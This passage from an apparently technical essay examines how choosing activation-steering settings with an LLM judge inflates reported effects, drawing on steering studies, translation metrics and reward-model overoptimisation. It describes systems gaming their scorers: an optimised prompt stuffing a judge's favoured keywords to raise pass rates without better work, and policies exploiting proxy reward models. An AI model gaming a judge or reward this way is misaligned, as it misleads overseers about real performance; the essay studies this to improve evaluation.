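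Assuming a normal distribution is less justified for the judge's errors than for noise. Averaging over many prompts makes the noise roughly normal, but nothing does this for the judge's errors. A judge could be accurate at 13 steering strengths and, at the fourteenth, give full marks to replies that only repeat the name of the concept. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how such errors change the result of selection. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

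El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a measure as the true goal plus an independent error. If the errors are normal, the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly among the top-scoring candidates. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning mostly small but occasionally enormous, the correlation can turn negative, and being more selective then makes the outcome worse. They suggest a rough limit on selectivity for such cases. If the measure correlates with the goal at 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive, and at 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. Picking the best of 14 strengths selects roughly the top 7%, which by the same rule would require a correlation of about 0.997, and few judges are likely to reach that. Most judges score on a bounded scale, though, so their errors cannot be enormous, and the rule is best read as a warning about rare, large mistakes.

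The last assumption is that the second judge's errors are uncorrelated with the first judge's. If they correlate at r and are about as large, the second judge removes only part of the judge error, and the measured lead is m(τ² + rβ²)/S. With 500 prompts and r = 0.5, the measured lead is 0.18, but the real lead is 0.12.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) relies mainly on a Gemma judge, and adds a Qwen judge so that a bias common to Gemma models would show up. The two judges' ratings correlated at 0.89 over 34,840 cases. That is good evidence against errors peculiar to one family, but the judges could agree because both make the same mistake. A correlation across thousands of varied replies also mostly reflects easy distinctions. Two judges may agree that a page of emoji differs from plain prose and still disagree about which of two neighbouring strengths is better, which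 is the decision tuning depends on.

### Why comparisons between methods suffer too

Selection also distorts rankings, because some methods have more candidates to choose from. A baseline that uses one fixed instruction has a single candidate, so m is zero and selection does not raise its score. Suppose the instruction works as well as the average steering strength in the example above. The chosen strength is really 0.06 better than the instruction, but it will appear 0.45 better on the five tuning prompts and 0.13 better on new prompts scored by the same judge.

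AxBench has a milder form of this imbalance. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose, so any judge error introduced by selecting a strength favours steering. Prompting still did better than steering, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison. It averaged 0.894 on the 0-to-2 scale, against 0.543 for ReFT-r1, the best steering method, which learns its direction by training.

Giving every method the same number of settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the winner's lead also depends on S. A method whose scores vary widely between settings gains more than a steady one. Cawley and Talbot found this with three classifiers. When they tuned each classifier afresh for every data split, the three were practically tied, with average ranks between 1.92 and 2.08. They then applied a common shortcut to one of them, tuning it on only the first five splits and using the median settings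 for every split. Its average rank improved to 1.23, and it appeared significantly better than the other two, a difference Cawley and Talbot call entirely spurious.

The bias didn't cancel when every classifier took the shortcut. On five of the 13 datasets, the shortcut inflated one classifier's score significantly more than another's, and in a separate test it inflated scores most when the tuning procedure was least reliable. A comparison can therefore rank methods wrongly even when they all went through the same flawed procedure.

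Some of the gain from selection is real, though, because anyone who uses steering will also choose a strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, and finds that current steering methods do not beat prompting on the trade-off between the intended effect and side effects. It still counts the adjustable strength as a reason to use steering, because it gives access to settings with a strong effect. In the formula, this benefit is mτ²/S, which also grows with the number of candidates. A fair comparison would preserve this benefit by letting each method tune, with as many candidate prompts as steering strengths. It would then score each winner on new test prompts, using a judge that played no part in the selection.

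### Picking from a list and optimising against a score

When researchers pick from a fixed list, inflation grows slowly with the length of the list. The multiplier m is 1.70 for 14 candidates, about 2.5 for 110 (the number of steered runs per behaviour in Hundia and colleagues' sweep), and still below 5 for a million. The candidates also exist before the judge scores them, so they can trigger its mistakes only by chance.

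An optimiser uses the judge's score for each candidate to build the next one, which can lead it toward the judge's mistakes. As it adjusts the 4,096 numbers in a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B, it will follow any change that raises the score, whether or not the behaviour improves.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and two of them match this distinction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but height is an imperfect guide, so the tallest recruits will tend to be less exceptional in ability than in height. The three-part formula describes this kind. The extremal kind occurs when optimisation pushes into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example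 of a scorer trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. It will keep rewarding extra length well after that has stopped helping.

Under the formula's assumptions, a candidate with a higher score is always better on average, but by less than the score suggests. In the extremal case, the true effect can fall while the score keeps rising, as Gao and colleagues observed with learned reward models. They also note that picking the best of n sampled answers searches close to the original model, whereas reinforcement learning moves further away because each step starts from the result of the last.

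Steering adds a danger because strong edits damage the text, and judges may be least reliable on damaged text. The three-part formula assumes that judge error is unrelated to the true effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the errors have their heaviest tails where the true outcome is worst, optimisation can make the outcome worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption in its formal treatment of Goodhart's law.

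Wahi gives an example from a system that reviewed contracts for legal compliance. One language model repeatedly rewrote the reviewer's prompt, and an LLM judge scored the reviewer's explanations. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the rewritten prompt told the reviewer to open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer became no better at finding defects. The process used the judge's scores to shape each new version of the prompt, without any gradients. A researcher who revises contrasting texts by hand after each round of scores is doing the same thing more slowly.

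This risk is greatest when the training reward comes from the same judge that later certifies the result. Testing on new prompts then gives little protection, because a stock passage full of keywords that the judge rewards would score just as well on contracts that were not used in training. Many optimised vectors are instead trained on example replies and scored by the judge only afterwards, so they can overfit the examples but cannot adapt to the judge.

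## Re-scoring fixed interventions with new prompts and new judges

Researchers can measure inflation directly by freezing a steering setting and scoring it again with new prompts, a new judge or both. Two recent studies report enough to estimate how far the score drops with new prompts alone, and the drop is small in both. Several studies compare judges with each other, but none measures how much a judge's scores are inflated for settings chosen using that judge.

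### A frozen setting on new questions

Raj ran the cleanest test with a single instrument, on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, survival instinct, preferring short-term rewards, and coordinating with other AIs. Each behaviour had separate questions for building the vector, choosing the settings, and the final test. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions respectively, and accepting correction, the smallest set, had 204, 68 and 68.

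Raj chose the layer first. In a coarse scan, Raj steered at every layer with strengths of −1 and +1 to find the layer where the two results differed most. Raj then tried nine strengths, from −2 to 2, at each of the nine layers around it, and chose the layer with the largest combined gain from steering toward the behaviour and away from it. The gain is the change in the average probability of the matching answer.

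Raj then added capability to the selection criteria. For each steering direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest gain among those that kept accuracy loss within a limit on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene). The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no strength met it, Raj kept the unsteered model.

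After this, Raj froze the setting. One that failed on the new questions counted as a failure, with no second choice.

Choosing a steering strength for each combination of four models, seven behaviours, two directions and three limits gave 168 choices. Some left the model unsteered and others repeated a strength already chosen under a different limit, which left 109 distinct settings. Their mean gain was 0.125 on the questions used for tuning and 0.124 on the new ones, so selection inflated the average by less than 1%. The settings also ranked in nearly the same order on both sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

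Scores for individual settings changed more than the average did. A setting's two scores typically differed by 0.019, or about 15% of the mean gain, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. If these differences are ordinary sampling error, each measured gain has a standard error of about 0.017. Picking the best of four equally good strengths with independent errors would then inflate the measured gain by about 0.017, far more than Raj found.

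The likely reason is that neither assumption held. A strength of 2 usually steers much harder than a strength of 0.5, and every strength was scored on the same questions. Also, where the capability limit ruled out the strongest edits, the chosen setting didn't have the highest behaviour score.

This result should apply to studies with a similar design, but not to every study that uses a split. Raj averaged probabilities over 68 to 300 questions, which is much less noisy than a judge's whole-number ratings of five replies. Raj also scored both parts with the same multiple-choice measure, so any error in that measure would appear in both scores.

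Raj checked whether the gains depended on what the vectors represent. In one control, Raj rebuilt each vector 20 times after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within pairs. The shuffled vectors had a mean gain close to zero on the test questions, but the real vector clearly beat them at only 72.5% of the 109 settings. At the others, at least one of the 20 shuffled vectors did about as well, so a gain at a single setting is weaker evidence than the average over all 109.

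Other studies use separate questions but don't publish the pair of scores needed to calculate a drop. Hundia and colleagues chose settings on validation questions and reported only the test results. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B scored worse with steering at the layers selected by their geometric index (0.82) than with no steering (0.86). The difference is two questions out of 50, but results like this tend to be missing from a table of best validation scores.

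*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* gives an indirect estimate of how much picking the largest effects exaggerates them. The study measured how steering toward one behaviour changes dozens of others, then recalculated these effects from two separate subsets of the prompts. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. If each subset was half of the prompts, the standard correction for test length puts the reliability of the full set at roughly 0.84 to 0.92. A researcher who picked the largest effects from the full set would then overstate by about 8 to 18% how far those effects exceed the average.

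### Why the capability limits held up less well

Raj also tested whether each frozen setting still met its capability limit on new benchmark questions. A setting survived if it met the limit and its behavioural gain was reliably above zero.

| Allowed accuracy loss | Choices that steered at all | Behavioural gain confirmed | Capability limit confirmed | Both confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
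| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | not given | not given | 43 (76.8%) |

Capability is harder to confirm than behaviour. The behaviour data only have to rule out a gain of zero, while the capability data have to rule out a loss larger than the limit, because Raj compares the limit with the lower end of a confidence interval. With about 1,500 questions per benchmark, that is hard to do when the limit is 1 point. Failures to confirm capability therefore do not by themselves show that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point, or that the loss went undetected on the tuning questions.

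Suppose an edit changes 2% of a model's answers, half for the better and half for the worse, so it does no net harm. If the bound is the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval, this edit would pass a 1-point limit on all three benchmarks only about 41% of the time, close to the observed 37.5%. An edit that changes 10% of the answers, again with no net harm, would pass a 3-point limit about 82% of the time, close to the observed 80% (44 of 55). The 2% and 10% are guesses, but they show that edits that do no harm on average could produce survival rates like these. Raj similarly cautions that low survival at the 1-point limit may partly reflect conservative bounds.

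Selection probably also contributed. Under a tight limit, a setting is more likely to pass the first round if it happened to do well on those benchmark questions, and that luck doesn't repeat. Here the selection noise is in the capability score rather than the behaviour score. Selection may also help explain why survival barely rises as the limit goes from 3 to 5 points, because a looser limit lets the rule choose stronger steering, which uses up some of the extra allowance.

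The survival rates are therefore weak evidence of how often steering damaged the models. They better support the conclusion that it takes more benchmark questions to show, for example, that steering lowers a benchmark score by less than one point than to show that it changed the behaviour.

### Best scores and held-out scores

Ye and colleagues give a second estimate of the drop, for scores from an LLM judge. In their main results, they report the best score across a grid of layers and strengths, using the same questions to choose the setting and to score it. They acknowledge that the absolute scores may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

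They also ran a held-out check of their central finding, that a vector read from the last token of an instruction steers better than one averaged over an answer. For each of five random splits of the questions, they chose both layers and the strength on one part, then scored that choice on the other. The table gives the lead of the instruction vectors over the answer vectors. The first and third rows are calculated from published success rates.

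| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning judge, best setting on the same questions | 0.217 | 0.313 | 0.305 |
| Tuning judge, setting chosen on other questions | 0.198 | 0.287 | 0.281 |
| Second judge, Gemma-3-27B | 0.208 | 0.221 | 0.194 |

The lead shrinks by 8 to 9% from the first row to the second. Ye and colleagues also ran the check on vectors from richer prompts, which combine an instruction, three worked examples and an unfinished answer. By the same calculation, the lead of these vectors shrinks by 6 to 7%.

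Each lead is the difference between two best scores, so these percentages leave out any inflation the two scores share. Ye and colleagues report only the leads for the held-out check, so the success rates could have fallen by more than the leads did. But a split also leaves fewer questions for choosing a setting, which makes the choice slightly worse, so part of the drop may be a real loss of quality.

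The estimates are also imprecise. The held-out lead for Llama has an uncertainty interval of 0.147 to 0.249, which includes the original 0.217, and the intervals for the other five comparisons also include their original leads. Still, all six leads shrank but remained large, so the conclusion about where to read the vector doesn't depend on tuning and testing on the same questions.

### A second judge for the same replies

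Ye and colleagues then had Gemma-3-27B rescore all the replies from six of their source conditions. It gave much higher scores than Qwen2.5-14B, the judge they had used for tuning. Averaged over the three models, the success rate rose from 0.476 to 0.841 for the instruction vectors and from 0.198 to 0.633 for the answer vectors, so the answer vectors scored higher under Gemma than the instruction vectors had under Qwen.

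Human labels suggest that Qwen, the stricter judge, was more accurate. Annotators who could not see how a reply had been produced agreed with Qwen on 348 of 400 replies, or 87%. Agreement ranged from 82% for refusals to 92% for mentions of a named thing, such as coffee. If Gemma scored the same answer-vector replies, it must have disagreed with Qwen on at least about 43% of them, so it probably disagreed with the annotators more often than Qwen did.

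With Gemma as the judge instead of Qwen, the lead of the instruction vectors was 4% smaller for Llama, 29% smaller for Qwen2.5 and 36% smaller for Gemma 2. These drops are not a clean measure of the shared judge error that a new judge should remove, because success rates near 100% leave less room for a difference between them. On a log-odds scale, which allows for this, the drops are about 24%, 18% and 6%, so Llama has the largest drop instead of the smallest. Ye and colleagues also don't say whether Gemma scored the settings chosen with Qwen or whether they chose the best setting again using Gemma's scores. In the second case, Gemma would have been used for tuning too.

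The broad ranking stayed the same, with the answer vectors last on every model, but some finer comparisons changed. On Gemma 2, vectors built from worked examples without an instruction scored 0.281 when Qwen was the judge, the same as the answer vectors. Under the second judge, they scored 0.825 and the answer vectors 0.685. The choice of judge therefore determines whether worked examples look clearly better than finished answers as a source of vectors on this model, or no better.

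Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, compared judges from two companies, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two Gemma 2 models continued the words "I think" while steered toward one of nine concepts, such as London, anger or weddings. The study built vectors either by contrasting activations or with sparse autoencoders. It then either added the vector to the hidden state or rotated the hidden state toward the vector without changing its length, which made 72 conditions in total. The score was a concept rating multiplied by a coherence rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

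The judges' scores correlated at 0.84, but GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.22 and Gemini 0.40. The difference hardly affects the comparison between methods:

| Model and vector | GPT-4o-mini: added | GPT-4o-mini: rotated | Gemini: added | Gemini: rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, contrast | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, contrast | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
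| Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Apart from ties, both judges rank the eight combinations in the same order, so they agree on which method did best.

How well steering appears to work depends on the judge. If a team required a score of 0.30, all eight combinations would fail under GPT-4o-mini's scores, while seven would pass under Gemini's. Relative improvements also differ. For contrast vectors on the smaller model, rotation adds 0.06 under both judges, which is a 27% improvement with GPT-4o-mini's scores and a 15% improvement with Gemini's.

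The choice of agreement statistic can hide disagreement between judges. Jafari and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha rises to 0.85 after they rescale both judges' scores to the same mean and spread. This rescaling is fair for checking rankings, but it removes the disagreement that matters for an absolute claim. They also report an intraclass correlation of 0.78 and describe it as absolute agreement, but the value matches the formula for consistency, which ignores a constant gap between judges.

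We also can't learn much about tuning from these correlations, because Jafari and colleagues tried 16 strengths in each condition but don't explain how they got one score per condition. If they took each judge's best score, they compared two separately tuned results. The figures would instead describe typical strengths, not the best-scoring ones, if they averaged across all 16.

### Agreement on all replies and agreement on successes

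Overall agreement can look impressive when most replies are easy failures. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, steered models to refuse or comply and used Gemma-2-27B as the judge. They compared its labels with those of two other scorers:

| | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Other scorer | HarmBench's trained classifier | Script that searches for refusal phrases |
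| Replies | 45,200 | 28,400 |
| What both look for | Compliance | Refusal |
| Share found by the judge | 10.0% | 46.3% |
| Share found by the other scorer | 11.5% | 34.4% |
| Agreement | 94.9% | 85.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The two comparisons are almost equally good by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, even though raw agreement was 94.9% in one and 85.2% in the other. About nine in ten replies to the harmful requests were not compliant, so two scorers with the same overall rates would agree on 81% of them by chance.

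The published rates can also be used to calculate what share of one scorer's successes the other confirmed, which is closer to what tuning depends on. They imply that the judge and the classifier both marked the same 8.2% or so of replies to harmful requests as successes. The classifier therefore confirmed only about 82% of the judge's successes, although the two disagreed on just 5% of all replies. For refusals, the script confirmed about 71% of the judge's successes, while the judge confirmed about 96% of the script's. The script looks for phrases such as "I cannot help", so it will miss politer or less direct refusals, and the judge may well be right about many of the replies that only it marked as refusals.

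Disagreement about successes has more effect in this study because of how Bodin and colleagues count them. A vector succeeds on a prompt if the judge gives the target label to a reply that hasn't broken down at any of the strengths they try, so one mistaken label can create a false success. The judge has several chances to make that mistake on each prompt, so an error rate measured over single replies understates the error rate of the final score.

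### Errors that new prompts repeat

A broken reply published by Hundia and colleagues shows how a judge can favour the wrong strength. They asked Gemma 2 9B whether it would accept a change to its conversational style, and steered it toward accepting correction. At a strength of 2, the reply was in fluent English and contained an agreement and a question about the book the model was supposed to imitate. At a strength of 10, the reply began with an agreement, then repeated a question about what would make things even better until the text ended.

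GPT-4o-mini gave the looping reply 0 out of 2 for fluency but +3 for accepting correction, on a scale from −5 to 5. That converts to 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale Hundia and colleagues use, where the unsteered model averaged about 0.6. A steering strength that produced only replies like this one could therefore beat the unsteered model. The +3 has some basis, since the reply's first sentence does accept the change, but a search that used only the behaviour score would favour damaged text.

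Hundia and colleagues give this as their reason for discarding settings with too many disfluent replies. The filter catches obvious breakdown, but the same model supplies both scores. They read examples and found the judge reliable, and left a systematic comparison with other judges for later work. Testing on new prompts would not have exposed the scoring error, because a looping reply to a new question would presumably get the same credit for its opening sentence.

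Multiple-choice measures can also share an error. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) keeps the test item, vector, layer, position and strength fixed and changes only how the answer options are laid out and labelled. On NormBank, a dataset about social norms, the steering effect followed an answer's place in the list used to build the vector more than its meaning. This happened under all five ways of reassigning the labels. Such a vector could score well on any number of new questions in the original format without controlling the intended behaviour.

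Raj's results are less vulnerable to this error because they depend on the meaning of the matching answer, whichever letter it has. A vector that merely favoured "A" would raise scores on some questions and lower them on others.

### The missing measurement

No steering study discussed here directly estimates shared judge error. To do so, a study would need to use one judge to choose a setting, then have that judge and an independent one score the chosen setting and some of the losing settings on new prompts. Without scores for the losing settings, the study could not distinguish a judge that scores every setting too high from one that overrates only the setting it chose.

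*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close. It steers models toward concepts unrelated to the question and counts how often they restart their answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the outcomes, and its scores had also helped set the steering strength. Four other language models also scored the outcomes, and the results did not differ significantly. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on one judge, although a non-significant difference does not show that there was none. The strengths were also set using the quality of the first attempt rather than the number of restarts, so there was less reason to expect an inflated restart count.

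Raj also used a new measure, an LLM judge that scored free-form replies from steering settings tuned on multiple-choice questions. Because the task changed too, a weaker effect could mean either that the first measure was wrong or that steering didn't carry over to free-form replies.

High agreement between judges can't fill this gap. Suppose a sweep tests 14 strengths with 100 replies at each. Two judges who agree on 95% of the 1,400 replies disagree on 70. Spread evenly, that is five disagreements per strength, which hardly matters. If all 70 fall at the winning strength, the first judge could report a success rate of 90% where the second would report 20%. Real cases will usually be much closer to the even spread, but tuning makes disagreements more likely to fall at the winning strength, because a strength is more likely to win if the first judge scores it too generously.

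## What other fields found when systems were tuned to their own metric

No steering study has measured shared judge error directly, but researchers in text generation, machine translation and reward modelling have come closer. Their systems usually had many more chances to exploit a metric than a sweep over steering strengths provides. The gaps they found therefore show what can go wrong, but are a poor guide to the size of the problem in a typical steering study.

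### Controlled text generation

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used an early relative of activation steering to make GPT-2 write positive or negative passages. Before each new token, they moved the model's stored activations several times in whatever direction raised the score of a small sentiment classifier. In the full version, they also generated several passages and kept the one with the highest classifier score. They warned that raising the score without restraint would soon produce text that merely fools the classifier, so they added two terms that kept the output close to what the unedited model would write.

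A second classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews, and human annotators evaluated the results. The classifier found the intended sentiment in 52.2% of the unsteered passages and 78.8% of the steered ones. The annotators found it in 19.3% and 73.7%, a gain about twice as large. The classifier probably understated the effect because it had to label every passage positive or negative, so many neutral passages received the intended label by chance, whereas annotators could answer "neither". Two measures can therefore disagree widely even when tuning has not inflated either score.

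One of the baselines was a GPT-2 model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to write positive text. The second classifier labeled 77.8% of this model's passages positive, but the annotators rated only 13.3% positive. Some of this gap comes from the rating method, since annotators compared each passage with one from the steered model. The steered model's human score ranged from 61.1% to 84.4%, depending on the baseline it was compared with.

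Dathathri and colleagues did not publish scores from the classifier they steered with, so readers can't calculate how inflated those scores were. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) reports scores from both the steering classifier and a separate one. Its method starts from a prompt followed by blanks and revises one word at a time. A language model proposes each word, and the method is more likely to accept it if it improves a combined score for fluency and sentiment. A 20-token text goes through more than a hundred proposals, and the sentiment classifier scores each one.

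They then scored the finished texts with this classifier and with a public one that they had set aside. They did the same for texts from the 2019 method, which had used its own classifier. The figures are the percentage of texts with the intended sentiment:

| Length in tokens | Mix and Match: its tuning classifier | Mix and Match: public classifier | 2019 method: Mix and Match's classifier | 2019 method: public classifier |
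|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3 | 65.1 | 71.7 | 58.0 |
| 20 | 96.3 | 65.9 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| 50 | 93.8 | 68.6 | 73.6 | 60.7 |

The tuned texts lose 25 to 30 points when the classifier changes. The 2019 method's texts lose 13 to 17 points although nobody had tuned them to the first classifier, which suggests that the public classifier is stricter on this kind of text. Subtracting that loss leaves about 12 to 16 points that tuning might explain. Changing the classifier also shrinks Mix and Match's lead by about two thirds, from 20–23 points on its own classifier to 7–8 on the public one, even though both are BERT models trained on Yelp reviews.

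A second experiment tuned the same system on two measures. The system rewrote sentences to make characters seem more or less active, for example by changing "wish" to "pursue". One measure was a trained classifier, and the other was a count of verbs from a published word list.

| What the system was tuned on | Success by classifier | Success by word list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original sentences) | 7.5% | 9.8% |
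| Classifier | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| Word list | 23.1% | 86.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 89.4% |

Tuning on the classifier also raised the word-list score substantially, so the improvement was probably real in large part. Tuning on the word list raised the classifier score only a little. A team that tuned on the word list and reported only that score would have claimed 86% success for edits that mostly failed the classifier. Tuning on both measures gives high scores on both but leaves neither as an independent check.

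Tuning can also make a score too pessimistic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a model less toxic by filtering its training data, filtering its output, and steering it with the 2019 method. They used Perspective API, a commercial classifier for online comments, both to filter the training data and to measure toxicity. When they combined all three methods, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt scored as toxic fell from 87% to 8%.

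Human raters agreed that average toxicity had fallen. But of the continuations that still scored very high for toxicity, they judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the mismatch grew as the interventions got stronger. After strong interventions, most of the texts the classifier flagged as likely toxic were false alarms. In one strongly filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

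This can happen even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, 83% of its flags are correct. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, only 18% are correct, because nearly all the texts are now harmless. A team that kept tuning on this score would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless texts that the classifier misreads. Welbl and colleagues found signs of such damage. Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting text about marginalised groups, more so than other text.

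### Machine translation

Translation researchers have a name for using the same or related metrics to tune a system and evaluate it. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call it metric interference. The clearest case is a common technique in which the system writes several candidate translations of each sentence and a metric picks one. They generated 20 candidates per sentence and repeated the selection with different metrics, including two language models trained as judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. COMET is a neural metric trained to predict human ratings, and chrF counts how many character sequences a translation shares with a human one. These are the results for Chinese to English, where higher is better in every column:

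| How each translation was chosen | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's default output | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |

Each of the three selecting metrics gives its highest score to the translations it selected. When Prometheus 2 did the selecting, its own score rose by 0.52. InstructScore, a second judge, rose by 0.08, a fifteenth of its gain when it was the selecting metric, and the conventional metrics COMET and chrF both fell. This table has no human ratings to show whether the translations improved, and chrF may underrate good translations that use different words from the reference. Earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen by a good metric to default output, so selection can improve translations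 even when the selecting metric exaggerates the improvement.

Pombal and colleagues compared scores sentence by sentence to see where the exaggeration comes from. They first replaced a small translation model with a larger one and used no metric to select outputs. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of English-to-Chinese sentences. They then kept the small model and let COMET select its outputs. The metrics still agreed on about 63% of sentences, but for roughly a third COMET went up while chrF went down. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average, a gain that would normally mean people prefer the new system 95% of the time. Comparing COMET scores with human ratings showed the same distortion.

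Selecting with BLEURT, another neural metric, also raised COMET scores more than the chrF scores justified, though less than selecting with COMET did. BLEURT and COMET have similar designs and training data, and their sentence scores correlate at 0.75. Tuning on one and reporting the other therefore reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

The problem appeared in 2024 at WMT, an annual conference where translation systems compete on new texts. A system that used the metric COMET to select its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Replacing COMET with another metric would not have fixed the ranking. For pairs of systems that included this one, COMET's agreement with human ratings was 0.828 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.822 and 0.820 for two other leading metrics.

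Pombal and colleagues tried to correct COMET by using other metrics to predict the score it would have given without interference. In their main test, the correction left agreement with human judgments at 0.828 and, among strong systems, raised it only from 0.678 to 0.685. Some variants did better, and the best reached 0.866, but the team identified it on the same test data, so selection may have inflated that figure.

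WMT relies on human evaluation instead. In August 2025, the organisers released automatic rankings in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They warned that these might favour systems that use a metric to choose among their outputs, and said that human evaluation would replace them. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but in the final results, people rated it considerably below the best systems (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*; Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). It was still the top performer among systems that kept to the competition's limits on models and data. Its lower human rating doesn't prove that its developers tuned it to the metrics, but the organisers concluded that automatic scores are biased.

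The plan for 2026 went further. According to a March announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), people would evaluate every system, and automatic metrics would no longer be used to exclude any. This would remove a less obvious source of bias, because if a metric underrates a system, human raters can't correct the error unless they see that system's output.

### Reward models

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, then use its score to train a chatbot. Gao and colleagues wanted to find out how far this score can be trusted, but that required far more human judgements than they could afford, so they treated the scores of a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language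 model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

Whether they let the proxy pick the best of n answers or used reinforcement learning, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). By this formula, going twice that far loses the whole gain, even though the proxy score is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues chose this form using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

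Larger proxies delayed the decline, as did proxies trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the original model did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. It only made training stop earlier, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

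The gold model is also the study's main limitation. Because the study treats the gold model's scores as the truth, it can't detect where those scores differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models correlate substantially with one another. If the gold and proxy models share errors, the gold score will keep rising after people would find the answers worse, and quality would start to decline earlier than the curve suggests.

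A follow-up looked at how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper bound on the improvement:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits what a model can gain by moving a distance K. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation can only fit the proxy's errors.

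To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

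Aouad and colleagues found each best score by trying different values of n and keeping the one with the highest gold score on the evaluation prompts. This is reasonable for measuring what a proxy could achieve, but a developer who sees only the proxy score would not know which n to choose. Their gold judge is again a model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Why reusing test data often does less harm

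New data would not have fixed most of these problems. A translation system that uses COMET to pick its outputs will do the same on new sentences, and COMET will overrate those outputs too. In other fields, the metric was sound and the mistake was reusing the data.

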